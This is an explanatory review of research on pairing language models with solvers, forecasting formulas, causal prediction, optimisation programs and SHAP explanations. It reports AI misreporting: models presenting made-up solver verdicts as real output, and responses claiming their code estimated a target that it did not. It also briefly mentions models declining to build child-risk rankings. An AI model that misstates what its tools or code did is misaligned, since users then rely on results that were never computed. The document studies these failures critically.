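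Some translations added obligations that were not in the contract, and the solver treated them as true. Wang and colleagues also asked the models to report the solver's verdict themselves. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, they gave a definite verdict when the real solver left the question undecided. Excluding the invalid programs lowers the highest figure to 28.6%. Presenting such a verdict as the solver's output is a fabrication, and software can prevent it by running the solver and passing on the actual result.

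When a question is undecided, the team proposes having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them. In the confidentiality example, the system would ask whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

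## Forecasting: starting from a quantitative baseline

Rules can't determine whether a share price will be above $300 next Tuesday, as they can a tax bill. An agent asked such a question usually searches the news, weighs the arguments in prose and gives a probability it hasn't calculated. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a hybrid method, AuditForecast. The agent must first compute a base probability, then list the factors that the computation leaves out and state how much each one changes the odds.

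### Four forecasts for one share price

Cao and colleagues compare four agents' answers to the question of whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The shares had closed at $297.84 the day before. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research ran 33 web searches, stressed the shares' recent rise and gave a probability of 75%. OpenAI's o3-deep-research listed arguments for both answers and gave 45%. An open-source research agent using GPT-5.4 gave 43%.

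The o3 report contains one rough calculation. It assumes a standard deviation of 1% for the daily price change and estimates a 30–40% chance of the required 0.7% rise. A normal distribution with that standard deviation gives about 24%. The report then raises its estimate to 45% without further arithmetic.

AuditForecast, also using GPT-5.4, ran 12 searches and answered 19%. It worked as follows:

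1. The agent chose a standard formula for share prices, in which the price moves randomly with no upward or downward trend.
2. It looked up the inputs: an overnight price of $296.71 and a daily standard deviation of 1.53%, which it estimated from recent prices and from the options market.
3. It ran the formula. A close above $300 required a rise of at least 0.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of 23.6%.
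4. It listed three factors that the formula ignores and gave each an odds multiplier: 0.85 for falling stock-index futures, 0.78 for the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback.
5. It multiplied the odds by all three numbers and converted the result back into a probability.

Apple did not close above $300, but one outcome cannot show which forecast was best. The language model still made most of the decisions in this run. It chose the formula, the inputs and the multipliers, and code did the arithmetic.

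### Updating the odds

The multiplication comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. For a yes-or-no event and evidence E, the rule is

P(yes | E) = P(E | yes) × P(yes) / P(E)

The same formula holds for "no". Dividing one by the other removes P(E):

P(yes | E) / P(no | E) = [P(yes) / P(no)] × [P(E | yes) / P(E | no)]

The left side is the new odds, which equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't happen. If the evidence has several parts that are independent given the outcome, the overall ratio is the product of their separate ratios. In AuditForecast, the old odds come from the base probability, and the language model estimates one ratio for each factor.

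Suppose that the base probability is 0.30. One factor favours the event and gets a multiplier of 1.5, and another counts against it and gets 0.8. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.429, so the update is

0.429 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.514

0.514 / (1 + 0.514) ≈ 0.34

The forecast rises from 30% to about 34%.

The independence assumption strongly affects the forecast. Suppose instead that the agent finds two newspaper articles about the same announcement and gives each a multiplier of 1.5. Counting the announcement once gives a probability of 39%, but counting both articles gives 49%. AuditForecast therefore prompts the agent to merge factors that share a cause and to leave out anything the base probability already covers.

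Merging can also discard real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial problems in which they could calculate the right answer exactly. Two sources each issue three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and one source's three reports agree. The reader should move to 86% if the reports' errors are independent, 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and only 65% if the reports are copies.

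When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed an instruction to count each source once. They did so in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct ones. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies. An agent that merges related factors therefore needs some idea of how closely they are related.

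### Accuracy on live questions

Cao and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 34% scores 0.436 if the event happens and 0.116 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so unlike accuracy scores, this measure does not reward confident guessing. But it depends on how hard the questions are, so scores from different sets of questions are not comparable.

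The questions came from Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and from the FutureX benchmark. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini answered 831 questions (562 from Polymarket, 220 from Kalshi and 49 from FutureX), and Gemini 3 Flash answered 709 in a separate run. The agents made every forecast in the week before the outcome was known, so the models could not have seen the answers in training.

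The comparison agent used the same language model and could search the web, but it had no required procedure for reaching a probability. For the two markets, the team also scored the market price at the time of each forecast, treated as a probability:

| Model | Questions | Free-form agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
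| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 0.1223 | 0.1211 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FutureX | 0.1671 | 0.1324 | – |

AuditForecast did better than the free-form agent in all nine comparisons. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the Brier score by 9% on Polymarket, 15% on Kalshi and 28% on FutureX. The FutureX figure is the least reliable because it depends heavily on the benchmark's easiest level, where the score fell from 0.2879 to 0.0932. The published averages imply that this level contains only about five of the 49 questions but accounts for more than half of the improvement. The effective Polymarket sample is also smaller than the number of questions,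 because one piece of news can move many share prices on the same day.

The hybrid beat the market price on Polymarket with all three models, but on Kalshi only with GPT-5.4. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4-mini lost narrowly and Gemini 3 Flash lost by more. Both trailed the market most on entertainment questions, where GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.1555 and the market 0.1073 (lower is better). GPT-5.4 had already beaten both markets as a free-form agent, so the hybrid design does not explain why it beat them. On Polymarket's sports questions, the free-form agent, the hybrid and the market all scored about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

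### The contribution of the base probability

To separate the formula from the language model's adjustments, the team looked at 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value, such as a share price, would cross a threshold. They also tested two time-series foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Developers train these models on many different series so that the models can forecast a new series from its history. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends both as baselines for hybrids.

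| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.1241 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.1237 |
| AuditForecast, base probability only | 0.0980 |
| AuditForecast, with factors | 0.0938 |

The base probability accounts for about 86% of AuditForecast's lead over Chronos-2, and the factors add the rest. The time-series models received one year of past values, while the agent could look up overnight prices and the options market's estimate of how much a share would move. Because of this difference, the result does not show that a simple formula forecasts better than Chronos-2.

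For questions about share prices, the agent chose the same kind of formula in 91.8% of cases. It was less consistent about the inputs, estimating future price movements from past prices, options or both. Whichever it used, the base probability alone scored better than the market price.

The tests of individual components used only 37 events. The full method scored 0.0764, and an agent that combined the same kind of base probability and factors in prose scored 0.0815. This comparison is the most direct test of the odds calculation, but the difference is so small that changing one forecast from 60% to 41%, for an event that happened, would be enough to produce it. The scores without the check for overlap with the base probability (0.0817) and without the check for related factors (0.0824) are just as uncertain.

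A larger test suggests that the required base probability matters more than a structured format. On 149 questions, a different version of the agent had to list its evidence, assign a weight to each item and combine the weights by any method. Its calculations were explicit, like AuditForecast's, but it almost always started from 50% without justification and added or subtracted the weights. With GPT-5.4, it did worse than AuditForecast, scoring 0.1241 on Polymarket and 0.1596 on Kalshi, compared with 0.1151 and 0.1462.

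### Judging the multipliers

Whatever formula the agent uses for the base probability, the language model chooses the multipliers by judgment, such as 0.85 for falling futures, rather than calculating them. To check these judgments, Cao and colleagues had a language-model judge search the web for what happened after each share-price forecast and compare it with the multipliers. The judge found that 73% of the multipliers pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. The forecasting model overstated effects much more often than it understated them.

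These percentages depend on hindsight. Falling futures can be a good reason to lower a forecast even if the shares then rise. The size of a multiplier is even harder to judge from one outcome. In the Apple example, a multiplier of 0.85 on its own would lower the forecast from 24% to 21%, and a single closing price cannot show whether that was too much.

The judge also found factors that the agent had missed. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove a broad market rally on April 22. The agent's search summaries often mentioned the ceasefire, but the agent listed it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for that day.

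*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people who adjust statistical forecasts also tend to overreact. Their adjustments can make a good forecast worse. In *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026), the language model Qwen3.6 used news and other context to revise forecasts from Chronos-2. The revisions reduced error by 6% on a set of US share prices, but increased it by 10% on transport data and 12% on retail data.

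*TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) describes a system that gives Chronos-2 a language model's forecast as an extra input. On 1,000 artificial series, the extra input improved the system's forecasts when the accompanying text described the coming trend correctly and made them worse when it described the opposite trend. Language-model forecasts that were both confident and wrong did the most harm.

### Unsupported inputs

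The AuditForecast study measures accuracy and does not count hallucinations. Two of the four Apple reports give the company's latest quarterly revenue as about $111 billion, while the o3 report gives $113 billion. At least one figure is wrong, but the Brier score uses only the final probability, so it cannot detect the error.

AuditForecast's reports make unsupported steps easier to find. In one published example, the agent forecast whether the Seattle Mariners would beat the St. Louis Cardinals at baseball. It used a formula that turns two teams' win rates into a probability. The win rates were 0.423 and 0.583, and the agent reported a base probability of 0.47, but the printed formula gives 0.34 for those inputs. The report mentions moving both win rates towards 0.5 because the season had just started, but not by how much. With 0.34 as the base, the multipliers the agent applied to it would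 have produced a final forecast of 43% instead of 56%.

In another example, the agent forecast whether the singer Olivia Dean would have more than 206 million streams in a week. It found her daily total on Spotify, multiplied it by seven to get 149 million, and assumed that streams across all services are 1.45 to 1.55 times the Spotify figure. The report gives no source for that ratio. Even the lowest ratio would put her at 216 million, so the stated base probability of 72% must also include a margin of error that the report leaves out.

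A reader can question both steps because they are written out. But as with the tax programs, running the formula does not check its inputs. The agent can also skip the formula, since the prompt allows a qualitative estimate when no quantitative model fits the question.

### Tests of similar hybrids

Other researchers have tested explicit updating with mixed results. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model one piece of evidence at a time and asked how strongly that piece supported each possible answer. The model replied with labels, which a program converted into likelihoods and combined with a starting probability. The starting probability came from past data where a reliable series existed. Otherwise, it was usually the language model's estimate before it had seen any evidence. The program kept only one piece of evidence from each group that shared a source.

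The comparison agent read the same evidence all at once. LEAP had a better Brier score than that agent with three of five language models, including Grok 4.20 Fast, where it scored 0.192 against 0.297. The two scored about the same with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and LEAP did slightly worse with DeepSeek-V3.2.

LEAP needed the starting probability to outperform the comparison agent. On a subset of the questions, LEAP scored 0.206 and the comparison agent 0.269 (lower is better). Without a starting probability, LEAP scored 0.281. Giving the comparison agent the same starting probability improved its score only to 0.251, so LEAP's separate handling of evidence also helped.

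Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no such gain. His agent keeps a written summary of the evidence and a probability, and the language model revises both after each search. He replayed the searches for 80 questions and replaced the model's revisions with explicit Bayesian updates. Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio.

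The best explicit version scored about 0.117 after conversion to the Brier scale, which was worse than the agent's own running estimate (0.088) but better than the starting probabilities alone (0.136). The explicit method worked best when Murphy shrank every update to 35% of its size on the log scale, which is consistent with overstated or overlapping evidence. He chose that percentage using the same 80 questions, so the test favoured the explicit method.

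Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even worse, producing inflated values that often pointed in the wrong direction. AuditForecast also asks for its multipliers directly, but it asks about named factors, whereas Murphy asked about whole sets of search results. AuditForecast also starts from a formula chosen for the question, while Murphy started from a market price or 50%. The comparison agents differ too. Explicit updating beat an agent that read all the evidence in one pass, but lost to one that revised its estimate after every search.

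Telling a model to reason in Bayesian terms can make its forecasts worse. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on 100 questions with older models and no tools. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning worsened the Brier score by 0.030 compared with a plain request for a probability. In a follow-up, a prompt that asked for odds under several conditions worsened it by 0.023. Asking the model to start with how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, but the gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

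### Learning the size of the adjustment

An alternative to asking the language model for multipliers is to weight its forecasts based on past results. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) did this for 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a group of human forecasters or a set of classical time-series models. Four older language models answered the same questions without web search and without seeing the existing forecast. A program then fitted the weights for each type of source, using only questions whose outcomes were known at the time.

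The best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts after calibration (0.0757). But combining the two reduced the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.4%. A less accurate forecaster can still improve a combined forecast if it tends to differ from the other forecaster in the direction that corrects the other's errors.

The benefit varied with the source. The score on Polymarket questions improved only from 0.0601 to 0.0597, a difference that could be due to chance. By contrast, AuditForecast had a clear lead over Polymarket prices, but its agents were newer, could search the web and answered different questions. Against the classical time-series models, the combination improved the score from 0.1737 to 0.1691, with almost no gain on questions about share prices.

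The fitted weights also show that language models add little in the most active quarter of markets and forecasting groups, where their combined weight was 3%, compared with about 20% in the least active quarter. Tiwari and colleagues then tested the method on 1,173 later questions that they had not used to develop it. The average gain was almost as large as before, but the 95% confidence interval included zero.

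## Agents that choose and build the quantitative model themselves

An agent that picks the wrong clinical calculator or mistranslates a tax case can still run a model that experts have checked. If the agent also builds the model, it can choose the wrong quantity to compute, and computing that quantity correctly won't fix the mistake. Anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened, but some predictions can never be checked this way. A hospital that enrols a patient in a care programme will not learn how the same patient would have done without it, so a model that predicts the wrong quantity can look accurate for years.

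### Predicting the wrong outcome

Suppose that a hospital offers a follow-up programme to patients who are likely to be readmitted, and asks an agent to build a model that shows who needs it most. The numbers here are invented. Without the programme, 40% of heart failure patients and 20% of pneumonia patients would return within a month. The programme cuts the rate for heart failure patients to 10%. In the past, doctors enrolled 80% of heart failure patients and no pneumonia patients, so the hospital's records show a readmission rate for heart failure of

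0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

The recorded rate for pneumonia is 20%. A model trained on all the records would rank pneumonia patients as higher risk, and the hospital would take places in the programme away from the people it was helping. The model would accurately describe what happened under the old policy, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without the programme.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. Let X stand for a patient's recorded features, T for enrolment (1 if enrolled, 0 if not), Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome the patient would have without the programme. A model trained on everyone estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for patients with features X. The hospital needs E[Y(0) | X]. If enrolment is unrelated to Y(0) among patients with the same features, then

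E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

and the agent can simply train the model on patients who were not enrolled. In the example, this gives the correct rates of 40% and 20%. The agent could also train on everyone with enrolment as an input and set it to "no" for each prediction, or give suitable weights to the patients who were not enrolled. All three procedures need some such patients of every kind. They also fail if doctors chose patients for reasons missing from the records. If doctors enrolled the frailest heart failure patients, the others were healthier than average, and 40% is too low.

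### Results with and without hints

Zhang and Coston gave 11 models a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code to build a predictive model. In the child-welfare setting, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report about a child, and the target is the risk of another report within six months if they don't investigate. The other two targets are healthcare costs without a care programme and earnings without job training. Each model answered each of seven prompts 30 times per dataset. Nobody ran the code, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether it used an acceptable procedure. In the main check on newer models, its verdict matched an author's on 104 of 105 responses.

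The basic child-welfare prompt asked for a model of new reports to "inform future screening decisions". It also mentioned that investigated families received services, so a careful analyst could have spotted the problem. A second prompt explained that these services might lower the risk and that workers would see the prediction before making their decision. Another version also defined high risk as the risk if nobody investigates. The table shows how often each model built the right target, with the three settings combined in the last two columns:

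| Model | Child welfare, no hint | Healthcare, no hint | Employment, no hint | Setting explained | Target also defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/90 | 38/90 |
| GPT-5 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 4/30 | 87/90 | 90/90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0/20 | 0/30 | 29/30 | 90/90 | 90/90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 2/90 | 18/90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 1/30 | 18/90 | 67/90 |
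| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 2/30 | 88/90 | 90/90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0/30 | 0/30 | 3/30 | 90/90 | 90/90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3/30 | 1/30 | 28/30 | 90/90 | 90/90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7/30 | 0/30 | 30/30 | 90/90 | 89/90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24/30 | 1/30 | 30/30 | 89/90 | 90/90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0/30 | 1/30 | 26/30 | 89/90 | 90/90 |

GPT-5.6 Sol declined ten times, and GPT-5 once, to build a model that ranks individual children. The study excludes these refusals, so two denominators are below 30.

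The five newest models almost always chose the right target once the prompt explained the setting in ordinary language. Some older models needed more explicit prompts. Haiku 4.5 chose the right target in 69 of 90 attempts when the prompt stated the target and the assumption in mathematical notation, and in all 90 when the prompt told it to train only on cases without the intervention. With that instruction, the six older models chose the right target in 534 of 535 responses, and the five newest did so in all 450.

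The high scores for employment may reflect familiarity with the job-training data, which researchers have used for decades to study this kind of problem. The low scores for healthcare are less serious than they look, because only 0.9% of the patients in that dataset were in the care programme, so average costs would be nearly the same with or without the correction. In the child-welfare data, workers had investigated about half of the cases, so skipping the correction could change many predictions.

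### Accurate descriptions of the wrong model

Without a hint, the five newer models built the right target in only 154 of 450 responses, although they described their code accurately in 449, according to the judge. The count of accurate descriptions is probably a little too high, because the judge missed all three inaccurate ones that an author found in a sample of 105.

Many responses noted the problem but did not correct it. GPT-6 Astra explained in 28 of 30 child-welfare responses that investigations affect the recorded outcomes, yet never corrected for it. Across the newer models, 86 child-welfare responses did this, and 63 of them stated that the predictions did not estimate the risk without intervention. A user who reads that warning can ask for a different model. These responses also followed the literal prompt, which asked them to predict the recorded outcome. The main results therefore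 measure how the models formulated the problem and provide little evidence about hallucination.

Zhang and Coston also measured how often responses were misleading. They counted a response as misleading if it claimed to estimate the intended target when the code did not, or if it made that claim while misdescribing the code. Among the older models, the rate was 3.8% without a hint (20 of 529) and 8.1% with the plain-language hints (131 of 1,619). Sonnet 4.6 produced half of those 131 responses. In one misleading response, the code used all the records, but the text promised a ranking by the risk "if a case were not screened in". The hints seem to have led weaker models to describe the right procedure without carrying it out. The newer models made misleading claims in 5 of 450 responses without a hint and 2 of 1,350 with one.

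Responses with correct code often left out the assumption the code depends on. When the prompt prescribed the training procedure, the older models named an assumption in 13 of 534 correct responses, and the newer ones in 95 of 450. Nothing in the other responses would lead a hospital to ask whether its doctors chose patients for reasons that weren't recorded.

Human review may not catch a wrong target either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Questioning the agent afterwards helped somewhat. When the older models were asked how confident they were that their child-welfare code avoided the distortion, they replied in 306 of the 410 cases where the code was wrong that it did not attempt to avoid it. But the question described the distortion, and the answers depended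 on the question's format. In 331 of 1,260 cases, a model gave this reply when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when offered categories.

### Optimisation programs with missing constraints

Businesses also use language models to turn planning problems into optimisation programs. Such a program has decision variables (the quantities to choose), an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints the plan must satisfy. A solver then finds the best plan that meets the constraints.

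Suppose that a bakery's oven has 200 slots a day. A loaf takes one slot and earns $2, while a cake takes two slots and earns $5. The bakery has promised a café at least 60 loaves. With x loaves and y cakes, the program is

maximise 2x + 5y

subject to x + 2y ≤ 200, x ≥ 60, y ≥ 0

Cakes earn more per slot, so the solver chooses 60 loaves and 70 cakes, for a profit of $470. If the language model omits the café's order, or reverses it to 0 ≤ x ≤ 60, the solver chooses 100 cakes and no loaves. The solver reports no error, and the wrong plan looks better because its profit is $500.

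The omission can also leave the answer unchanged. If a cake earned only $3, loaves would earn more per slot and the best plan would be 200 loaves, for $400, with or without the café's order. A test that compares the program's answer with the correct one would pass both versions. The bakery would discover the missing constraint only after the price of cakes went up.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) study this kind of hidden error in *OptArgus*. They had 13 language models write a mathematical formulation and solver code for each of 484 problems, and experts in operations research checked all 6,292 results. Of the 4,788 programs that gave the correct optimal value, 580 (12%) still contained a modelling error. The rate ranged across models from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained for optimisation.

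Ranking models by their final answers alone can therefore be misleading. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B matched the correct value most often, on 90.3% of problems, but only 71.9% of its programs were fully correct, which ranks it seventh on that measure. Kimi-K2.5 matched the correct value on 88.6% of problems, and 85.1% of its programs were fully correct.

Li and colleagues call all these errors hallucinations, although many of the 83 types are ordinary modelling errors. Errors in decision variables, such as allowing a plan to use two and a half trucks, were the most common. They affected 1,126 programs, compared with 571 for errors in constraints and 92 for errors in objectives. The team left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because the problems were too easy for them to produce many errors, so the rates do not describe the best current systems.

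The team's detector, OptArgus, compares the problem description, the formulation and the code. A coordinating agent sends each case to specialists in objectives, variables, constraints or implementation, and fixed rules then remove duplicates and rank the findings. The team compared it with a single agent that did the whole check in one call, using the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
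|---|---|---|
| Correct programs with no false alarm (484) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors, top finding in the right category (1,266) | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Planted errors, top finding of the exact type (1,266) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural programs, F1 score (6,292) | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The F1 score combines the share of wrong programs that the detector flags with the share of flagged programs that are wrong, and a perfect score is 1. Experts found errors in about a third of the natural programs, so a detector that flagged every program would score about 0.50. The single agent scored barely higher. OptArgus did clearly better, with 0.617, mainly because it flagged fewer correct programs, but that score still means many missed errors, false alarms or both. On constraint errors alone, it scored 0.579.

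### Code in place of reasoning

An agent can write correct code and still misjudge how much its results prove. For example, a short program can confirm that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. But at n = 40, the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An agent that stopped at 39 and concluded that the expression is prime for every whole number would have made a logical mistake, even though its arithmetic was correct.

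In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for such shortcuts in competition mathematics. They used a language model to select 1,679 problems for which Python code is useful but cannot provide a complete solution. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, attempted 1,000 of them with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. The largest gain was for o4-mini, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

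The team then had GPT-5 judge the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer. With the interpreter, arithmetic and algebra mistakes became less common. But logical errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common for nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

The overall decline in reasoning was small. Solutions written with the interpreter omitted 48.8% of the steps in the reference solution, compared with 46.2% without it. Some of those steps may have been unnecessary, because a problem can have several valid proofs. The judge preferred the solution without code in 52.4% of comparisons. The larger effect emphasised in the paper's abstract, that solutions without code won "up to 41.5% more often", is the result for GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions without code won by 58.6% to 41.4%. For Claude Opus 4, the judge preferred the solutions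 with code just as strongly.

The disadvantage of using code generally grew with the number of tool calls, though harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker proofs. The authors also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as especially suspicious, and found that 54.3% substituted computation for reasoning. Because they picked the worst cases, this percentage does not indicate how common such substitution is overall.

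Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the habit a hallucination even when the final answer is correct, which matches the "procedural" sense of the word. For someone who needs only a number, more right answers outweigh a few gaps in the argument. The gaps matter more if the user relies on the argument itself, for example to conclude that a safety limit holds in every case when the agent tested only some.

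The team tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a sentence telling the model to treat code results only as hints. The judge preferred the new solutions to the original ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was further training on pairs of solutions with the same answer, to teach the model to prefer full reasoning to a version that relied on code. The judge preferred the trained model's solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and omitted steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy reached 27.6%, a gain of only six problems in 1,000. A separate model that scores individual steps rated the trained version slightly below the original (83.3 against 85.9), so whether the reasoning improved depends on the measure.

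### Taking the model from an expert

If language models choose the wrong quantity or rule, experts could supply the right one. The prompt that told the models which records to train on worked almost every time, much as expert-written rules improved the tax results. But this requires someone who already knows the right procedure.

*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) proposes a way to obtain decision rules that experts have never written down. Its main example is a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant. Kovalerchuk and Fegley asked Perplexity, a search service that uses several language models, for help with this decision. It produced 20 reasonable questions, sorted into groups. It suggested combining the answers through a majority vote, a weighted score or a rule with deal-breakers, but it had no information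 about which of these, if any, the team would use.

In their method, the language model suggests the factors and the expert decides how to combine them. The expert judges selected combinations of answers, and software infers others by assuming that a better answer to any question never makes the decision worse (monotonicity). Seven yes-or-no questions give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Suppose the expert would not apply if the project did not fit the funding call, even if every other answer were favourable. That judgment determines the decision for all 64 combinations in which the project does not fit. In the paper's worked example, four judgments determine the decision for 83 of the 128 combinations.

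Kovalerchuk and Fegley also calculate how wrong a language model could be if it guessed the rule. They define three rules for five yes-or-no factors: a new idea, a familiar topic, collaborators, a qualified team and past success.

- The cautious rule requires all five, so it accepts 1 of the 32 combinations.
- The middle rule requires a new idea, a qualified team and at least two of the other three factors. It accepts 4 combinations.
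- The risky rule requires a new idea and any one other factor. It accepts 15 combinations.

The rules are nested, so a looser rule accepts every combination that a stricter one accepts. If the team follows the risky rule and the language model guesses the middle one, they disagree on 15 − 4 = 11 combinations. The guess is then wrong on 11 of all 32 combinations, or 34%, but it rejects 11 of the 15 that the team would accept, or 73%. If the team's true rule lies between those two, the guess is wrong on at most 11 combinations, because the risky rule accepts and the middle rule rejects every combination in dispute.

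With 20 factors, the gap between the two rates is much larger. The corresponding risky rule accepts 8,191 of 1,048,576 combinations, and the middle rule accepts 219. They disagree on only 0.76% of all combinations, yet the middle rule rejects 97.3% of those the risky rule accepts. A rule can therefore have a low overall error rate and still reject almost every proposal the team would want to submit.

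These percentages show how large the error could be if a team and a language model held these three rules. They do not measure how often language models hallucinate. The authors acknowledge that they constructed all three rules and did not observe them in a real team or in a model's output. The calculation also gives every combination equal weight, although most of the million would rarely or never occur.

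In earlier studies that Kovalerchuk and Fegley review, a human radiologist supplied rules for diagnosing breast cancer and recommending biopsies from 11 yes-or-no features of a mammogram. The dialogue took less than an hour and about 40 judgments for the two rules, whereas judging every combination of features for both would have taken 4,096. The rules matched the radiologist's own diagnoses in 18 of 30 test cases. The other 12 depended on features outside the 11.

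## Explaining a prediction from feature attributions

Many prediction models combine hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can tell by reading the trees why one loan applicant's risk came out at 42%. Developers therefore compute how much each feature contributed to the prediction, then have a language model explain those numbers in a paragraph. The prediction is already complete at this point, so any new errors come from the language model's description, which researchers can check against the exact numbers.

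### Dividing up one prediction

The most widely used method is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". It adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

Suppose a bank's model gives applicants an average default risk of 20%. One applicant has defaulted before, wants a 48-month loan and earns $85,000 a year, and the model predicts a 42% risk for her. SHAP adds these features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the prediction. The long loan raises the prediction by 10 percentage points when it is added before the earlier default and by 16 when it is added after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the loan's share is 13 points. The earlier default raises the prediction by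 14 points when it is added before the loan and by 20 when it is added after, so its share is 17. Her income lowers the prediction by 8 points in every order.

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier default | Yes | +17 points |
| Loan length | 48 months | +13 points |
| Income | $85,000 | −8 points |

The shares always add up to the prediction:

20 + 17 + 13 − 8 = 42

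For n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, and f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature i.

These values show how each feature affected the model's score, not how it affects the borrower's chance of repaying. A shorter loan would probably lower the applicant's score, but the table does not show whether it would make her more likely to repay. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that explanations written by language models can present a feature's contribution as a cause and add claims that the numbers do not support.

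### Comparing the paragraph with the table

A faithful narrative would tell the applicant that her earlier default raised the prediction most, that the 48-month loan also raised it, and that her income lowered it. A language model can depart from the table in several ways:

- A rank error gives the wrong order of importance, for example by calling the loan length the main reason.
- A sign error reverses a feature's direction, for example by stating that her income raised the risk.
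- A value error misstates a fact about her, such as a 60-month loan.
- An added cause explains why a feature matters, for example that people with long loans lose track of their budgets. The table neither supports nor contradicts this.

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) automated the checks on rank, sign and value. One language model writes the narrative from the SHAP table. Another extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each feature, and a program compares them with the table. In a validation test, GPT-4o wrote 60 narratives from scrambled tables and also did the extraction, and the program flagged all 60. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives themselves. Seven contained a mistake or were too vague to check, and the program wrongly flagged one of the other 53.

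Added causes were harder to score. The researchers tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. It rose for 42 of the 47 explanations they had deliberately made unreasonable. But it did not reliably rise when a language model had to explain an implausible table, probably because the model produced a reasonable-sounding justification.

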